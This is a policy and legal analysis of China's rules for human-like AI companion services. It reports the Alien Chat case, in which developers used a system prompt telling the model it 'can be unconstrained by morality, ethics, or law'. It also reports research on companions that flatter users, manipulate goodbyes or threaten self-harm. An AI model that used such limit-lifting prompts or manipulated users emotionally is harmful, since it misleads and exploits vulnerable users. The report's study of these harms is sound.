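# China's December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services and the law they became

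## What the draft was and why China wrote it

AI companion apps are chatbots that play a person. A user picks or designs a character and talks with it by text or voice, sometimes over a long period. The character might be a boyfriend, a figure from a television series or a relative who has died. In December 2025 China proposed its first rules specifically for these services.

The draft required the company behind an app to tell users clearly that they were talking to a machine and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The company would also have to watch for extreme emotion and signs of dependence, and intervene when it found them. If a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the chat and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Apps would need a guardian's consent before offering children emotional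 companionship, and could not play the relative of an elderly user. Companies generally could not train their models on a user's chats without that user's separate consent.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC; 国家互联网信息办公室), the national internet regulator, published the 32-article draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments by email and post until 25 January 2026 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other central bodies issued a revised text, the final measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, China Daily). The final measures also have 32 articles, but the numbering and some of the substance differ from the draft.

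### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The CAC oversees what people in China can publish and read online, and it has led much of the country's rule-making on AI. Under Article 4 of the draft, its national office coordinates supervision of companion services across the country, its local offices do the same in their own areas, and other ministries keep their existing powers. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the final measures are a joint order with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, all listed at the head of the Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

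"Interim measures" are a fairly low-ranking type of rule in the Chinese system. Statutes passed by the national legislature rank highest, followed by administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, and then by rules from individual ministries and agencies. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), places China's AI rules on this lowest level, under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Under Article 2 of the draft, any statute or administrative regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence. Article 29 says violations are to be punished under those higher laws. Where they set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct, and in serious cases suspend the service, but the draft creates no fine of its own. The word "interim" signals that the authorities expect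 to revise the rules, though the draft set no date on which they would lapse.

Rules of this kind are also general. An instruction to "assess users' emotions" does not specify what an engineer should measure or how often. In China that detail tends to come from technical standards, and the most important standards body for AI is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) traces how this method developed. The 2023 measures on generative AI required companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but gave them no test to pass. Some months later TC260 issued a document setting out how to check training data and model outputs for illegal content. When the CAC regulated the labelling of AI-generated material, the rule and its accompanying standard both took effect on 1 September 2025.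 For companion services, TC260 called for submissions towards an accompanying standard while the CAC was still revising the draft. Singer and Sheehan see a benefit in this arrangement but warn that, done badly, it produces a vague regulation with an overly prescriptive standard.

China also took other steps to regulate AI and robots around the time it issued the final measures. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) points out that within a few weeks in spring 2026, ten departments issued rules on ethics reviews for AI, the industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoid robots, and the CAC sought comments on separate rules for digital humans.

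### Who uses companion apps

China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, according to the official China Internet Network Information Center. People aged 19 or under made up 26.4% of them, more than any other age group, according to the People's Daily (人民日报) report *AI成为未成年人“聊天搭子”，如何引导* (2026). That is roughly 159 million young users. Both figures include people who use chatbots for homework or office work, so they show the potential audience for companion apps rather than the actual one.

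According to Caixin Global's *China's AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025), the dedicated apps attract mainly women between 16 and 25, and their makers borrow heavily from romance games. One such game, *Mr Love: Queen's Choice*, passed 7 million App Store downloads in its first month in 2017. Companion apps have had more trouble keeping users. Social media attracts curious people, but they need many conversations before they trust the app's privacy or find the character convincing. The business looked weak even before the draft. In November 2025 Xingye, one of the leading apps, removed characters and accounts in bulk for breaking its community rules, and X Eva, from the Xiaoice chatbot business, announced that it would close at the end of the month, according to a Chinese press report collected in the OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash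 in China* (2025).

General chatbots also offered companions. ByteDance has a separate product, Catbox (Maoxiang in China), on which people create and share AI characters and stories, but it also let users build characters inside Doubao, its general chatbot. Users could give a Doubao character a name, a role and a voice, including a clone of their own. Alibaba's Qwen offered many ready-made characters and others that users had published, as 冯 (2026) reported for the Southern Metropolis Daily in *拟人化互动服务之变*. Siu, Osawa and Yang, in *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*, describe a 15-year-old in Shanghai who relied for emotional support on a companion inside Doubao, which they call China's most popular chatbot app. A rule aimed only at apps advertised as companions would not have covered her use of Doubao.

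The best Chinese data on confiding in AI come from a 2025 survey of 8,563 pupils in seven provinces and cities, conducted by Sun Hongyan and her team at the China Youth and Children Research Center. Of these pupils, 61.7% used AI, and 35.2% said they chatted with it or told it their private thoughts. Among those who used AI, 46.4% said they turned to it rather than to the people around them when something troubled them. The most quoted answer, from 21.5%, was that they only wanted to talk to AI and not to real people. In *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), published on the day the rules took effect, the state news agency Xinhua used the survey to explain them. The survey is weak evidence of harm, though. The answers were self-reported, the questions concerned AI in general, and a single survey cannot show whether chatbots draw children away from other people or whether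 lonely children seek out chatbots.

### Trouble at home before the draft

Most of the Chinese cases before the draft involved sexual content. In April 2023 the AI developer MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores over pornographic content. Its product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they had created, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

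Two years later the Shanghai branch of the CAC summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a popular companion app that English-language reports call "Dreamland AI". Chinese regulators routinely use such summonses to tell a company's managers what is wrong and demand that they fix it. According to MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025), the meeting took place on 19 June 2025, and the regulator told the company to correct its content moderation at once and strengthen its oversight of AI output. Sixth Tone reports that the reason was vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. The Southern Metropolis Daily reporter 彭 (2026) recalled the summons in *南都AI伴侣乱象调查续* in July 2026, when Zhumengdao was promising another clean-up two days before the final measures took effect.

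The CAC was running a national campaign against AI misuse at the time. Between April and the day after the summons, regulators dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The campaign's stated targets included face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content, but not emotional dependence.

In the most serious case, two developers were tried in a criminal court over Alien Chat, an app they launched in June 2023 and offered to young people as a source of companionship and emotional support. They connected it to a foreign language model and wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it answers a user, that overrode the model's limits on sexual content. The app had about 116,000 registered users, some 24,000 of them paying, and took in 3.63 million yuan in membership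 fees, according to the first judgment as summarised in 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Police arrested the two in April 2024 after a user reported the app. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, they had not carried out a security assessment or registered the service, and they told the model in one prompt that it "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law".

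Police examiners drew a random sample of 12,495 stretches of chat from 150 paying users. They classed 3,618 of them (about 29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. Sexual chat was therefore common among paying users, but the sample doesn't show how common it was across the whole app, because nearly four-fifths of registered users paid nothing and were not sampled.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Prosecutors had charged them with spreading obscene material, but the court accepted that private chats between one user and a machine are not dissemination. It instead cited the 2023 measures on generative AI and held that a provider is responsible for the content as its producer, which matters for any company that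 offers AI characters.

The defence contested nearly all of this. One developer's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that his client had edited the prompt to make the model better at meeting users' emotional needs, that foreign models of the time were prone to sexual replies, and that users had steered private conversations in that direction. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned why developers who at most helped users should go to prison when nobody had charged the users. Both arguments appear in South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The appeal took almost a year, with hearings in January and May 2026. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai First Intermediate Court upheld the sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material, according to a defendant's family cited in the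 Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). The final conviction therefore includes the element that the first court had found missing.

Evidence of psychological harm in China was much weaker when the CAC wrote its draft. In CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons mention a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under its influence, but they give no name, date or source. Singer and Sheehan found no Chinese incident as widely publicised as the American ones. The authorities had already used existing law to close Alien Chat and jail its makers, so obscenity alone does not explain why the CAC wanted new rules.

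### Where the concern with dependence came from

China has tried for years to keep children from spending too long on screens. In 2021 the government tightened its limits on minors' gaming, and days later officials called in Tencent and NetEase to reinforce the message (The Star, *China tells Tencent, Netease of need for tighter games oversight*, 2021). The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose what a feed or video app shows next, required a version for minors with limits on content and time. Mobile internet providers must also offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The 2023 measures on generative AI called for steps to prevent addiction, but Singer and Sheehan describe this provision as vague and note that no details or enforcement followed. They treat the December 2025 draft as the first use of China's anti-addiction measures on AI systems. That is fair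 if AI means chatbots, but the 2022 rules had already applied such measures to recommendation algorithms.

Concern about chatbots in particular entered official documents in September 2025, a few months before the draft, when a leading Chinese standards body released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework, a catalogue of AI risks that is influential among Chinese policymakers, listed addiction to and dependence on human-like AI products, along with their power to influence what users do. Singer and Sheehan link the entry to Chinese policy circles' attention to the American lawsuits against Character.AI.

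The fullest official explanation was published with the draft by Li Qiangzhi, a deputy director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises his commentary in English. Li names three risks. Companion services collect people's most intimate thoughts, which could be leaked or misused. Their human-like design can foster irrational attachment and lead people to withdraw from real social life. And where age checks and content filters are poor, vulnerable users may come to psychological or even physical harm. He gives the rules three aims: to "safeguard digital personas" and human dignity, to guard against addiction and dependence, and to protect life and safety. Privacy is the first risk he lists, but none of the aims is specifically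 about it, even though the draft's limits on training with chat records were among its most costly demands on companies. His examples of safety incidents involve Character.AI in the United States and Replika in Italy, not the Chinese services Zhumengdao or Alien Chat.

Li's commentary also defends companion AI, citing the State Council's 2025 opinions on "AI+", a national programme to spread AI through the economy and daily life. The opinions promote companion AI and its use for emotional support. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) quote the same document's call to speed up "companion-type" applications and trace the idea to the 2017 national AI plan, which called for assistants capable of emotional interaction.

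So the CAC was writing limits for an industry that the cabinet had just told the country to build. The draft both restricts and encourages that industry. Article 3 promises "inclusive and prudent" supervision, and Article 6 encourages providers to expand into cultural communication and companionship for the elderly once they have shown that their services are safe. When the final measures came out in April 2026, a CAC official named childcare as one of the growing uses of human-like AI and cited possible harm to minors as one reason to regulate it.

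## Which AI services the rules cover

The draft's scope depends mainly on Article 2, which covers AI products and services offered to the public in China that both imitate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other means.

The first two features exclude a company's in-house tools, which do not reach the public, and apps made only for users abroad, which do not reach the public in China. Geopolitechs adds that the rules do not cover speech-to-text tools and image generators because these do not imitate a person. The list of media excludes almost nothing, so the rules cover companions that only write messages as well as those with animated faces. That seems right, since 段 and colleagues argue that users often project more feeling onto a companion without a face or body. Whether the rules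 cover a service therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "emotional interaction", which the CAC did not define.

### Why a general chatbot could fall under the draft

Singer and Sheehan point out that nearly every public chatbot imitates human thinking and communication in some sense, and that most will interact emotionally if a user prompts them to. For example, a homework app will probably offer condolences to a user who says her father has died. The draft set no minimum length for the emotional interaction, did not require the provider to design or advertise the app as a companion, and listed no exempt services. Four days after the draft was published, the Han Kun lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2025) asked in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* whether it excluded purely factual conversation.

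Two later articles support a wide reading. The guardian-consent rule in Article 12 and the easy-exit rule in Article 18 applied only to an "emotional companionship service", a narrower term the CAC would not have needed if every regulated service were a companion. The draft seems to have covered a broad class of chatbots that interact emotionally, with extra duties for companion apps. Singer and Sheehan draw the same inference. Article 31 also fits this reading, because under it providers in health, finance and law still had to follow the rules of those sectors, and few people would call services in those fields companions.

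The inference is not conclusive, because the CAC left the narrower term undefined too and people in the industry used it loosely. Three months before the draft, 赛迪研究院 (CCID), a research institute under the industry ministry, described the market in *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025). It divided "emotional companionship products" into apps and physical devices such as plush toys, and listed emotional interaction among their functions, along with role-play and psychological healing. Companionship is therefore the wider category in that paper, whereas it is the narrower one in the draft. The drafters may have used the two phrases for much the same thing.

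Singer and Sheehan also doubt that the CAC meant to regulate every chatbot. Almost all Chinese AI companies train on their users' chats, so the draft's consent requirement would have hurt the whole industry, and regulators had been making compliance easier for three years. They suggest that the rules could cover a kind of behaviour instead of a kind of product. The rules would then apply to an app when a conversation turned emotional, but not while it was helping with a spreadsheet. This would require a definition of when a conversation becomes emotional.

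### Hong Yanqing's test

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260 and regularly helps to draft its standards, had proposed a way to do this by February 2026. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, his test has three criteria:

1. The system can recognise emotions, and this function is active.
2. The results of that recognition affect what the model produces.
3. The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

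A dialogue that meets any two of the criteria counts as emotional interaction. This test is attractive because an engineer could check the first two criteria by inspecting the software, without having to judge what the user feels.

Emotion recognition can affect a reply only if it is running, so a system that meets the second criterion also meets the first. In practice, the test requires active emotion recognition plus either an effect on the output or an empathetic style. A companion with a tender, pre-written personality and no emotion recognition would meet only the third criterion, so it would not be covered, however attached its users became.

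The scope of the test then depends largely on what counts as recognizing emotion. Some systems use a separate program to label each message as sad, angry or calm. A large language model doesn't need one, because it has learned from human writing how people answer a sad message. If only a separate program counts, a virtual boyfriend running on an ordinary language model could fall outside the rules. If it also counts when the language model itself detects the user's mood, nearly every chatbot meets the first two criteria whenever someone sounds upset, which makes the test about as broad as the draft.

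The test also doesn't depend on how long someone has used a service. A shop's complaints bot that detects anger and switches to an apology meets the first two criteria in a single reply, even though nobody has formed a relationship with it.

Applied literally, Hong's test could even discourage safety features. Suppose a homework app outside the rules added, as a precaution, the kind of distress detector that the draft required of regulated services. The app would meet the first criterion immediately and the second once the detector changed a reply. The rules would then cover the app until its maker switched the detector off. A standard based on the test would need to disregard emotion recognition used only to protect users.

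Judging one dialogue at a time also creates a problem for duties that apply before any dialogue starts. An app can show a reminder when a chat becomes emotional, but it cannot go back and collect an emergency contact at registration, which the draft required for minors and older users, or carry out a security assessment before launch. Whether those duties apply has to be decided for the service as a whole.

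### What the final measures changed

The five issuing bodies kept the basic structure of Article 2 but narrowed its scope. In シティユーワ's translation, the final measures cover services that imitate a natural person's personality, thinking and communication and provide *sustained* emotional interaction. A second paragraph gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples. A third exempts customer service, knowledge question-and-answer, work assistants, education, scientific research and similar services if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction.

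The final measures no longer include a separate category of "emotional companionship service", which removes the two layers that made the draft look broad. The duty to let users leave now applies to every regulated service, and a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors has replaced the draft's consent rule for companions.

段 and colleagues draw the line at the word "sustained", so on their reading the rules centre on long-term companionship and exclude a one-off chat with a service bot. But Article 2 does not specify whether one three-hour conversation counts as sustained, whether five minutes every night for a month does, or whether the app must remember the user from one day to the next.

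董 and 汪 think the definition is still too vague. They separate functional interaction, whose purpose is to give information or complete a task, from emotional interaction, and warn that including the former would raise companies' costs and spread regulators too thin. They suggest looking for four signs:

- the exchange continues over many turns with the same user;
- the system adapts to that user's history or preferences;
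- its emotional responses go beyond the task, into comfort or keeping up a relationship;
- the main purpose is to build something like a human relationship rather than to get something done.

A service does not have to show all four signs. Unlike Hong's criteria, the signs do not depend on a particular technology, so a companion service could not avoid the rules by leaving out an emotion detector. But they are harder to measure. The two authors' proposed new wording for Article 2 is also narrower than their list, because it would cover services whose "main function or feature" is to establish, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship. A general chatbot could show the first three signs with a lonely user and still fall outside that wording.

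Commentators differ slightly on whether the exemption for customer service and the other listed services depends on the type of product or on how it behaves. 段 and colleagues write of an exclusion for tool-like services, which sounds like a list of products. In シティユーワ's translation, the listed services are exempt only if they also don't involve sustained emotional interaction. The second reading is stronger. If the label were enough, a company could exempt a virtual girlfriend by putting it in a study app and calling it a tutor, and the condition would have no purpose.

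Read this way, the exemption is logically redundant, because the first paragraph already excludes services without sustained emotional interaction. It still helps makers of ordinary service bots, who can point to an explicit exemption. Not everyone had understood the exemption by the day the measures took effect. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, a report for the state-run Economic Information Daily, listed customer service first among human-like interactive services (郭, 2026).

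马 (2026), a researcher at Renmin University, proposes in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* to replace the single line between regulated and unregulated services with grades based on how strongly a service imitates a person. The grade would reflect how developed the character is, how far it caters to the user's emotions, how strongly the design encourages people to return and how persistent the interaction is. Services with higher grades would have heavier duties on labelling, time limits, minors and leaving the service. This would help fill a gap in Article 3, which provides for supervision by category and level but sets no levels.

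### Five services under both texts

The table applies the two definitions to five common products. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not decisions by a regulator.

| Service | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual boyfriend | Inside | Inside |
| General chatbot that a user confides in every night | Probably inside | Unclear |
| Language tutor with a persona | Unclear | Outside, unless it also keeps up an emotional relationship |
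| AI toy that holds conversations | Inside if it responds emotionally | Inside if the emotional exchange is sustained |
| Shop's service bot | Possibly inside | Outside in normal use |

Nobody disputes that the rules cover virtual boyfriends. A virtual boyfriend with a realistic face may also come under the CAC's separate draft rules on digital humans. According to 段 and colleagues, the companion rules concern how an algorithm treats the user, while the digital-human rules concern whose identity it takes on, and so deal with matters such as permission to use a real person's face or voice.

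A general-purpose AI service that someone confides in every night is the hardest case, and it may affect the most people. The user's relationship with it is plainly sustained and emotional, but the provider offers the same general tool to everyone and cannot know before launch who will confide in it. A test based on behaviour would probably cover the service, at least for that user, especially if it remembers earlier conversations and returns to them. The service would fall outside the rules if the test were its main function.

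Article 22 of the final measures requires a security assessment when a provider launches a human-like interactive service or adds related functions. This suggests that a character feature inside a general chatbot can trigger the rules without making the whole chatbot a companion. Companies seem to have drawn a similar line when they withdrew character features. That line leaves out users who confide in a general chatbot without using a character feature.

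Geopolitechs thought that whether the draft covered a language tutor would depend on the purpose of the interaction, the intent of the design and the depth of the relationship. The final text makes this easier to decide. A tutor called Emma who corrects grammar and praises good answers falls under the education exemption. If Emma also asks each evening about the user's break-up and acts sad when he misses a lesson, the exemption no longer fits. It is hard to settle such cases with a list. The redraft by 董 and 汪 would include services that simulate a teacher-pupil relationship and exclude those that explain school subjects, but Emma does both.

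The final measures mention only services, where the draft had "products or services", but the change probably matters little for toys, because a toy that holds a conversation is providing an interactive service. 段 and colleagues give children's companion toys as their typical example of a physical device with emotional interaction. A plush rabbit that only plays recorded phrases would not be covered, because it does not imitate human thinking. In 法治日报's *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li discusses the measures' provisions on sustained emotional interaction in connection with companion robots, though he thinks such robots still need more detailed standards. As a sign of demand, one maker announced more than 13,000 orders for a full-size humanoid robot before its launch event in June 2026 had ended.

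Shops that use customer-service bots benefit most from the revision. Under the draft, a bot with a friendly name that apologised to an angry customer arguably had all the features needed to be covered. The final measures exempt such a bot unless the shop also uses it for something else, such as flirting with customers and messaging them every day to make sales.

Characters in video games have no such exemption. 董 and 汪 propose exempting characters that talk only about the game and avoid subjects such as mental health and self-harm, citing a similar exception in California's companion chatbot law. Without an exemption, the measures could cover an AI character in a romance game if the player has a lasting relationship with the character.

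### Foreign companies and model suppliers

Lawyers disagree on whether a company based abroad must comply. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft did not limit providers to Chinese companies, and that its wording could include a service supplied from abroad to people in China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a briefing on the final text, concludes that the new measures probably do not apply to companies based abroad, because the 2023 measures on generative AI expressly cover foreign providers and the new ones do not mention them.

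The draft and the final text use nearly the same words about the public in China, so the change between them does not explain the disagreement. Those words specify where the users are but not where the provider is, which favours 贾 and 龙's reading. But both texts also require a provider to send its security assessment to the CAC office in the province where it is based, and a company with no base in China has no such office. Together with the contrast to the 2023 measures, this makes Latham & Watkins' reading somewhat more likely. The rules may still affect a foreign company indirectly, since app stores must check the assessments and filings of the companion apps they list.

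Alien Chat was a Chinese app built on a foreign model. Its developers were in China and offered the service to the public, so under the new rules they would be the provider wherever the model came from.

The duties of the model's supplier are less clear. Article 30 of the draft defined a provider as an organisation or person that uses AI to provide human-like interactive services. The final measures do not define the term, yet Article 11 gives providers duties about data for pre-training, which a toymaker renting someone else's model does not control. 董 and 汪 propose separating companies that deal with users from those that supply models or technical interfaces. A supplier that could not foresee the use would have only general duties, such as lawful training data and basic security. One that knew, or should have known, that a customer was running a risky companion service and set no reasonable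 limits would share responsibility according to fault.

### The technical standard

TC260 is preparing a mandatory national standard, "Basic Security Requirements for Anthropomorphic Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence", that may answer some of these questions. SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes the draft as it stood in April, with a basic and an enhanced level. A new working group on AI security discussed it at a meeting in Zhuhai that ended on 3 April. The group debated dependence on AI, the protection of children and users' control over what a service remembers about them. It also debated whether the standard's classification was too coarse, which bears directly on scope.

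The standard was meant to be written alongside the measures so that the two would match, but the final measures came out a week after the meeting, and the working group now has to revise its text substantially. Its leaders expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027, nine months after the measures took effect. There was no such gap with the labelling rules.

In late November 2026, according to 马, the only mandatory national standard for these services was still the one on labelling. The others were voluntary and separately covered emotion-sensing technology, data security and recommendation algorithms. Courts usually treat a voluntary standard as a guide to how careful a company should have been, not as a duty in itself, so a mandatory one would carry much more weight.

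Singer and Sheehan expected the accompanying standard to define emotional interaction, but emotional interaction will be difficult to measure. 马 describes the same problem with another phrase in the measures, "excessively catering to users", and says that hours of use, turns per day, use at night and the share of emotional words are only indirect signs of it. These are also the obvious ways to measure "sustained emotional interaction", but a student who practises French with a chatbot for two hours every night would score as high on hours, turns and night use as someone who has fallen in love with one.

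## Banned content, emotional manipulation and leaving a conversation

Article 7 of the draft listed eight kinds of banned activity. About half would be familiar to website operators in China, such as threats to national security, obscenity, gambling and defamation. The newer bans cover how an AI companion treats its user, for example by making false promises, damaging relationships or manipulating emotions. Geopolitechs described these harms as harder to regulate. In Article 8 of the final measures, the five issuing bodies kept the familiar bans and rewrote the newer ones.

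| Subject | Draft Article 7 | Final Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| National security, illegal religious activity, rumours | Item 1 | Item 1, with a longer list that includes subversion and terrorism |
| Obscenity, gambling, violence, inciting crime | Item 2 | Part of item 1 |
| Insult, defamation, other people's rights | Item 3 | Part of item 1 |
| False promises; damage to social relationships | Item 4 | No ban on false promises; damage to relationships is now part of a ban on excessive catering (item 5) |
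| Encouraging suicide or self-harm; verbal violence; emotional manipulation | Item 5 | Item 2, without emotional manipulation |
| Leading users into unreasonable decisions | Item 6 | Item 6, only if it harms the user's lawful rights and interests |
| Extracting information | Item 7: classified or sensitive information | Item 3: state, work and trade secrets, private matters and personal information |
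| Content harmful to minors | None | Item 4 |
| Other violations of law | Item 8 | Item 7 |

The final text narrows the familiar bans in two ways. It applies only to providing a service, whereas the draft covered "providing and using" one and so also bound users who coaxed a character into writing obscene text. It also refers only to generating illegal content, whereas the draft covered "generating and disseminating" it. This second change suits a product whose output usually reaches one person, and it avoids the dispute in the Alien Chat case over whether a private chat counts as dissemination.

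### The draft's relational bans

The CAC did not explain what it meant by "false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) contains a possible example. The study used interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions, along with chat excerpts from most of them. One woman asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, right away, and she concluded that he "probably really did love me". The promise was false, but it would seriously affect her behaviour only if she acted on it, perhaps by turning down a human partner.

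The ban on services that damage social relationships was very broad, because the CAC's Chinese text did not require intent, dependence or a minimum degree of damage. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed, who used ByteDance's Maoxiang, liked that her companion would always tell her she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. Another woman's companion told her that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her. Friends say such things too, but a strict regulator could have treated either remark as damaging a relationship.

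Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, sees this breadth as part of a wider approach. She argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) that the draft treated artificial intimacy as a risk to people's real social ties, as well as a possible cause of suicide or self-harm.

Item 5 of the draft banned emotional manipulation that harms a user's dignity and mental health. Item 6 banned algorithmic manipulation, misleading information and "emotional traps" that lead a user into an unreasonable decision, even if the decision did no harm. A character that claimed it would fade away unless the user bought it a gift would fit item 6 well.

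### What the final text narrowed

The final measures no longer mention false promises or emotional traps. They also replace the broad ban on damaging relationships with a rule that has three linked elements, as City-Yuwa's translation makes clear: the provider caters excessively to the user, this causes emotional dependence or addiction, and the user's real relationships suffer. On this reading, an inspector has to show all three. An AI companion that always sides with its user against her boyfriend would not break the rule unless she also became dependent on it and the relationship suffered.

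The manipulation clause also has a new condition. A provider violates the clause by using emotional manipulation or similar means to lead a user into an unreasonable decision that harms the user's lawful rights and interests. 段 and colleagues give improper sales pressure and investment advice as examples. The clause should work best in such cases because financial losses are relatively easy to prove.

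The final text's narrower clause works less well where the damage is psychological. When one woman tried to break up with her companion on Character.AI, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book. The woman told Chen and Hiniker that the threat scared her a lot and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. The draft directly covered such threats as emotional manipulation that harms mental health. Under the final text, an inspector would have to classify the threat as "verbal violence" or something similar, or identify an unreasonable decision that harmed her interests. The narrower clause gives companies more certainty, but it leaves out some very cruel things a companion can say.

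The ban on extracting information, by contrast, became wider. It now covers content that draws out private matters and personal information, something companions do all the time. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a study of five companion apps, found that Replika shows users a "diary" supposedly written by their companion, and that some entries seem to encourage users to reveal more about themselves. Taken literally, the final wording could cover a companion that asks how a date went. The authorities probably mean deceptive or pressuring questions, since a companion needs to be able to ask about its user's life.

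### Does flattery harm relationships?

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery from an AI system "sycophancy". According to 段 and colleagues, the catering ban exists because an AI that is always patient and positive may change what users expect of other people and weaken their social skills.

General-purpose models flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. According to its 2025 preprint, talking to a flattering model made participants less willing to repair a conflict with another person. They still trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. The flattering model also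 mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

A longer experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what Article 8 describes. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People given the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given the neutral one. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the flattering chatbot's users spent just as much time with other people. They became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

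This gives the catering ban some support. Flattery made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but they showed no sign of withdrawing socially. The experiment used advice chatbots rather than virtual partners and lasted only three weeks, so the effect of a companion that someone has talked to for a year could be larger. Even a larger average effect would not prove that an app had damaged a particular user's marriage. The ban will be much easier to apply if regulators accept evidence about a product's typical effects.

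They also need to decide when catering becomes "excessive". *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to view excitement favourably and obsequiousness unfavourably, and sycophancy was consistently linked with empathy. A rule that punished warm replies would therefore remove much of what users want from a companion. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that makes its companion less agreeable may lose users to a competitor that does not.

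However, sycophancy does not seem to be getting steadily worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery in successive general models and found no substantial upward trend in either.

### The right to leave

Article 18 of the draft required emotional companionship services to offer an easy way to exit. When a user asked to leave by button or keyword, the provider had to stop the service promptly and could not obstruct the exit. Article 19 of the final measures covers every regulated service and adds voice commands as a way to ask to leave. It also forbids providers from obstructing an exit by continuing the interaction.

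That addition matters because companions often respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the conversation going. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers classified the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

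The study's widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming the companion would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the character physically holding the user back.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies, and then an "End Conversation" button appeared. In the table, the effect size is the difference from the neutral reply, in standard deviations.

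| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Effect size for messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | n/a |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.31 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.53 |
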